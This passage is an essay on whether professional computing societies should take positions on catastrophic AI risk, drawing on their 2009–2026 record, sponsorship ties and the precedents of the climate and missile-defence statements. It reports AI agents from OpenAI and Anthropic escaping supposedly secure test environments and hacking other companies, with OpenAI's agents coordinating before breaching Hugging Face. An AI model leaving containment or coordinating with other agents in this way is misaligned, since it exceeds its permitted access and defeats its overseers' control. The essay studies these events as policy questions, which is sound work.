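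My best guess is that the change reflects individuals and authors far more than institutions, but names and dates can't show what caused it. Between 2009 and 2025, AI improved enormously, Russell joined the panel, and AAAI let chairs write their own chapters, all of which push the text in the same direction. Separating their effects would take evidence that isn't public, such as the panel's early drafts or Rossi's reasons for choosing her authors. The chapters that AAAI plans to add to the 2025 report could help a little. If other researchers write about safety and reach the same conclusion as Conitzer and Russell, the choice of authors will look less important.

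## Should a professional society take a position on catastrophic risk?

Many eminent members of professional societies have warned about AI in their own names, but the societies have mostly stayed out of the debate. Whether the societies should join in depends on what they would say. They have good grounds for naming the safeguards that AI still lacks, but poor grounds for giving a probability of extinction or denying the danger outright. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their agents had left test environments and broken into other companies' systems. AAAI, ACM, IEEE and BCS don't appear to have taken an official position on these events.

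### The case for speaking

The goals listed on AAAI's website include promoting the responsible use of AI and "increasing public understanding" of it. A society with those goals should explain to the public any reasons its members have to expect a catastrophe or to think the fear is misplaced. The 2009 panel's reassurance fell short of this standard because the chairs never published the arguments behind it.

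Panels and surveys improve public understanding without committing anyone to a view, which AAAI could give as a reason to rely on them. But they leave journalists to decide what to emphasize, and most coverage of the 2025 report passed over its warning about missing safeguards.

People may also take a society's silence as reassurance. A minister could reasonably assume that if AI were close to getting out of control, the largest bodies of computer scientists would have said so. This effect is plausible but hard to demonstrate, and there is no sign that anyone cited the societies' silence as a reason for calm. By September 2026 the AI companies themselves were warning about AI safety, and ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. The societies' silence left people who distrusted the companies' motives with one fewer independent source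 to consult.

A society's position also doesn't have to depend on one person's reputation. Critics can dismiss Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as one man's change of heart, but a society's later leaders can defend, update or withdraw its position. That only helps if somebody does the work, and AAAI never finished its 2009 report. IEEE's rule that most positions expire after about three years helps because it makes the Board look at the evidence again.

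### The case against

Members disagree about the risk of extinction, so a society that spoke for all of them would misrepresent many. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, about half or more of the researchers put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad below 10%. Many people join a society for a journal or a conference discount and never agreed to let a council speak for them on the subject.

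But researchers agree on much else. O'Donovan and colleagues found that AI researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that the experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. A society could state such points and record any dissent, as IEEE's rules allow. This only partly answers the objection, because most points of wide agreement are not about catastrophe.

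The probabilities are also poorly grounded. O'Donovan and colleagues cite research in the sociology of technology predicting that the people closest to a technology will be less certain about it than those one step removed. If that holds for AI, a computing society that stated a probability with confidence would hide the doubts of its best-informed members.

A society can warn without putting a number on the risk, though. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a panel of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly studied the incident. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel reported that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also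 declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI would stay controllable. A computing society could have said the same. A government couldn't use such a statement to decide how much to spend on AI risk compared with pandemics, but the statement is enough to justify better containment.

A society loses credibility if its statement proves wrong. If AI caused or nearly caused a catastrophe, BCS would struggle to regain credibility after the flat denial in its 2023 letter. A society that predicted disaster within ten years would have a similar problem if the decade passed without one. The best protection is to publish the reasoning behind a position and say what evidence would change it, which neither BCS's letter nor a bare warning does.

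The hardest objection to answer is that other bodies are better placed to advise. The UN panel has members from every region and a mandate from governments, and it published its findings about two months after the breach. Government institutes can test unreleased models, but a computing society usually has no access to them, and its volunteers have other jobs.

Those bodies advise governments, however, while ACM can tell an individual engineer what its code requires when an agent leaves its test environment. ACM's members also work at many of the companies concerned, so a clear duty to report could reach people whom a UN brief would not. These are good reasons for a society to speak about professional conduct, but weaker reasons for it to issue a general forecast about humanity's future.

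### Sponsors and employers

Any statement about AI companies raises the question of who funds the society. AAAI (2024) thanked a mixed group of sponsors for supporting its 2025 conference. The top tier was a brain research institute and Turing, a company that helps train language models and describes its work as accelerating AGI. Baidu and Ant Group, two large Chinese technology companies that develop AI, ranked lower, alongside universities, the Fulbright programme and the US National Academies. None of the leading American AI companies was among the main sponsors.

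AAAI did not give the amounts, and there seems to be no published figure for the share of AAAI's, ACM's or IEEE's income that comes from AI companies. ACM and IEEE earn most of their money from publications, conferences and dues. Companies contribute to all of these by buying subscriptions and paying for their staff to attend, so a list of sponsors understates how much the societies depend on companies. Google also funds ACM's $1 million Turing Award prize. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both won it and later warned about AI, so the money did not stop them from speaking out, but this is little evidence of how it affects ACM.

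Employers are a more direct concern. Three of the sixteen voting members AAAI lists on its Executive Council work for IBM Research (Francesca Rossi, Pin-Yu Chen and Michael Katz). Another voting member, Zico Kolter, is listed only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He also chairs the OpenAI board committee that has the final say on releasing new models, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's reporting.

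If AAAI's Council debated a statement on the Hugging Face breach, one of its voters would be responsible for overseeing safety at the company involved. He would probably also be the best-informed participant. It would be sensible for him to explain what he could and then abstain.

People with ties to AI companies are not always reassuring about the risk. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined Kolter's committee in September 2026, he wrote that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the near term, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Researchers who worry about the risk also have influence inside AAAI, where Bart Selman co-chairs the committee on US initiatives and policy.

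There is no evidence that sponsors or employers have changed what any of these societies has said about catastrophic risk. Good evidence would be, for example, a draft that a committee weakened after a company complained. IEEE-USA suggested licensing earlier in 2023 and left it out of its November position, but nothing connects the omission to a company. If companies had a veto, they would probably also have removed that position's demand for liability and the strict conditions in ACM's principles.

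This doesn't settle the matter, because a conflict of interest can influence people without anyone applying pressure. A researcher who hopes for a company's grant or access to its models may avoid an awkward subject and leave no record of having done so. The bias could also run the other way, as Dietterich suspected of safety organisations and their donors. The societies could easily dispel much of the suspicion by publishing what each sponsor pays and listing their officers' outside roles.

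### How geophysicists and physicists took positions

The American Geophysical Union (AGU), a society of earth and space scientists, adopted its first position on climate change in 1998 and a stronger one in 2003. A panel of members drafted the 2003 text, and AGU's Council adopted it. The panel concluded that natural influences could not explain the rapid warming of the late twentieth century. It included John Christy, a climatologist well known for doubting that warming would be severe.

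AGU could draw on broad scientific agreement. By 2003 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had published three major assessments. The historian Naomi Oreskes later examined 928 abstracts of climate papers published between 1993 and 2003 and found none that rejected the view that human activity was changing the climate. Even so, when AGU revised its position in 2013, one member of the drafting panel, Roger Pielke Sr., dissented and published his own version.

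The American Physical Society (APS) was more divided when it took up missile defence in the 1980s. President Reagan wanted a shield against nuclear missiles, partly based on lasers and particle beams. Thousands of scientists had pledged to refuse the programme's money, while others were working on it. APS asked a study group with access to classified information to assess whether the weapons could work. In 1987 the group reported that the candidate weapons needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality, and that finding out whether they were feasible would take a decade or more of research. The APS Council then issued a separate statement opposing any early commitment to deployment.

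APS separated the physics from the policy, so a physicist who supported missile defence could accept the study and reject the Council's advice. A computing society could do the same by having a technical group report on whether anyone can reliably contain an AI agent during testing, and then having its council decide what to recommend.

APS was less careful in its 2007 statement on climate change, which called the evidence for global warming "incontrovertible". The Nobel laureate Ivar Giaever resigned in 2011 over that word, and APS dropped it when it revised the statement in 2015. The finding was sound, but the overconfident wording gave critics something to attack for years. BCS took a larger risk with its letter, which was just as categorical about a question on which researchers are far more divided.

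The comparison with climate change suggests that societies should be cautious about taking a position on extinction risk from AI. Geophysicists could measure warming that had already happened, and they had decades of data to test their models against. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes, and AI researchers agree far less than climate scientists did in 2003. The question APS answered in 1987, whether a particular technology could do what its supporters promised, is closer to what computing societies could usefully examine.

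### The societies' responses in 2026

The breach gave the societies a concrete event to respond to. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had also been communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face.

Within days, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organised the *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), whose fifteen signatories asked President Trump on 30 July for an investigation with independent auditors. In September, 28 organisations signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objecting that the White House was keeping its new process for reviewing the most capable models confidential. The second letter's signatories included a national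 association of voice actors, but no computing society signed either letter.

What the four societies published in 2026 came mainly through individuals, or was about something else:

- AAAI put four past presidents, including Eric Horvitz and Selman, on a panel about the future of AI at its January conference, as the programme published by AAAI shows. That was six months before the breach.
- Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, wrote about who answers for AI agents in high-stakes work. Their August column came from the newsletter of ACM's special interest group on AI.
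- IEEE-USA (2026) urged a committee of Congress on 23 June to pass a bill that would give more researchers the resources to experiment with AI. This was an institutional letter, but it came a month before the breach and dealt with access to research.
- BCS's website carries an undated article by one of its fellows, Holt, in *Chatbot-only governance is over*, which recommends human approval for agents' actions, monitoring while they run, and ways to shut them down rapidly.

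The silence may not be complete, because a statement from a regional unit or a committee could have attracted little notice. But a prominent position by any of the four on the breach or the White House's review process would probably have been easy to find.

Other professional bodies have moved faster or spoken more bluntly. In March, the president of the Institute of Internal Auditors responded to a White House plan for AI legislation within three days, in The IIA's *Statement on the White House National Artificial Intelligence Legislative Framework* (2026). The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people work with machines, took sides in a dispute over military AI. HFES's *The AI Danger In the Making* defended Anthropic's view that AI was not suitable for autonomous operations or mass surveillance, and accused the officials who had punished the company of "reckless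 disregard" for safety. It cited research from the society's own field, including evidence that people who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to step in. The accusation will have lost the society some goodwill in Washington, which larger societies may not want to risk.

The arguments for silence justify some of what the four societies left unsaid. The breach didn't show how likely extinction is, and the UN panel was better placed to explain what the breach meant for loss of control. But disagreement about extinction doesn't justify silence about agents breaking into other companies' computers, which hardly any member would defend. ACM could have explained how its code applied to the engineers involved, and any of the four could have asked for a public technical account of how containment failed.

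The July letter's request for independent auditors gives professional societies a more practical way to contribute. Somebody has to decide what makes such an auditor competent and what an audit of an AI company should cover. IEEE writes technical standards and BCS registers professionals, so both have relevant experience and could help without taking a position on extinction.
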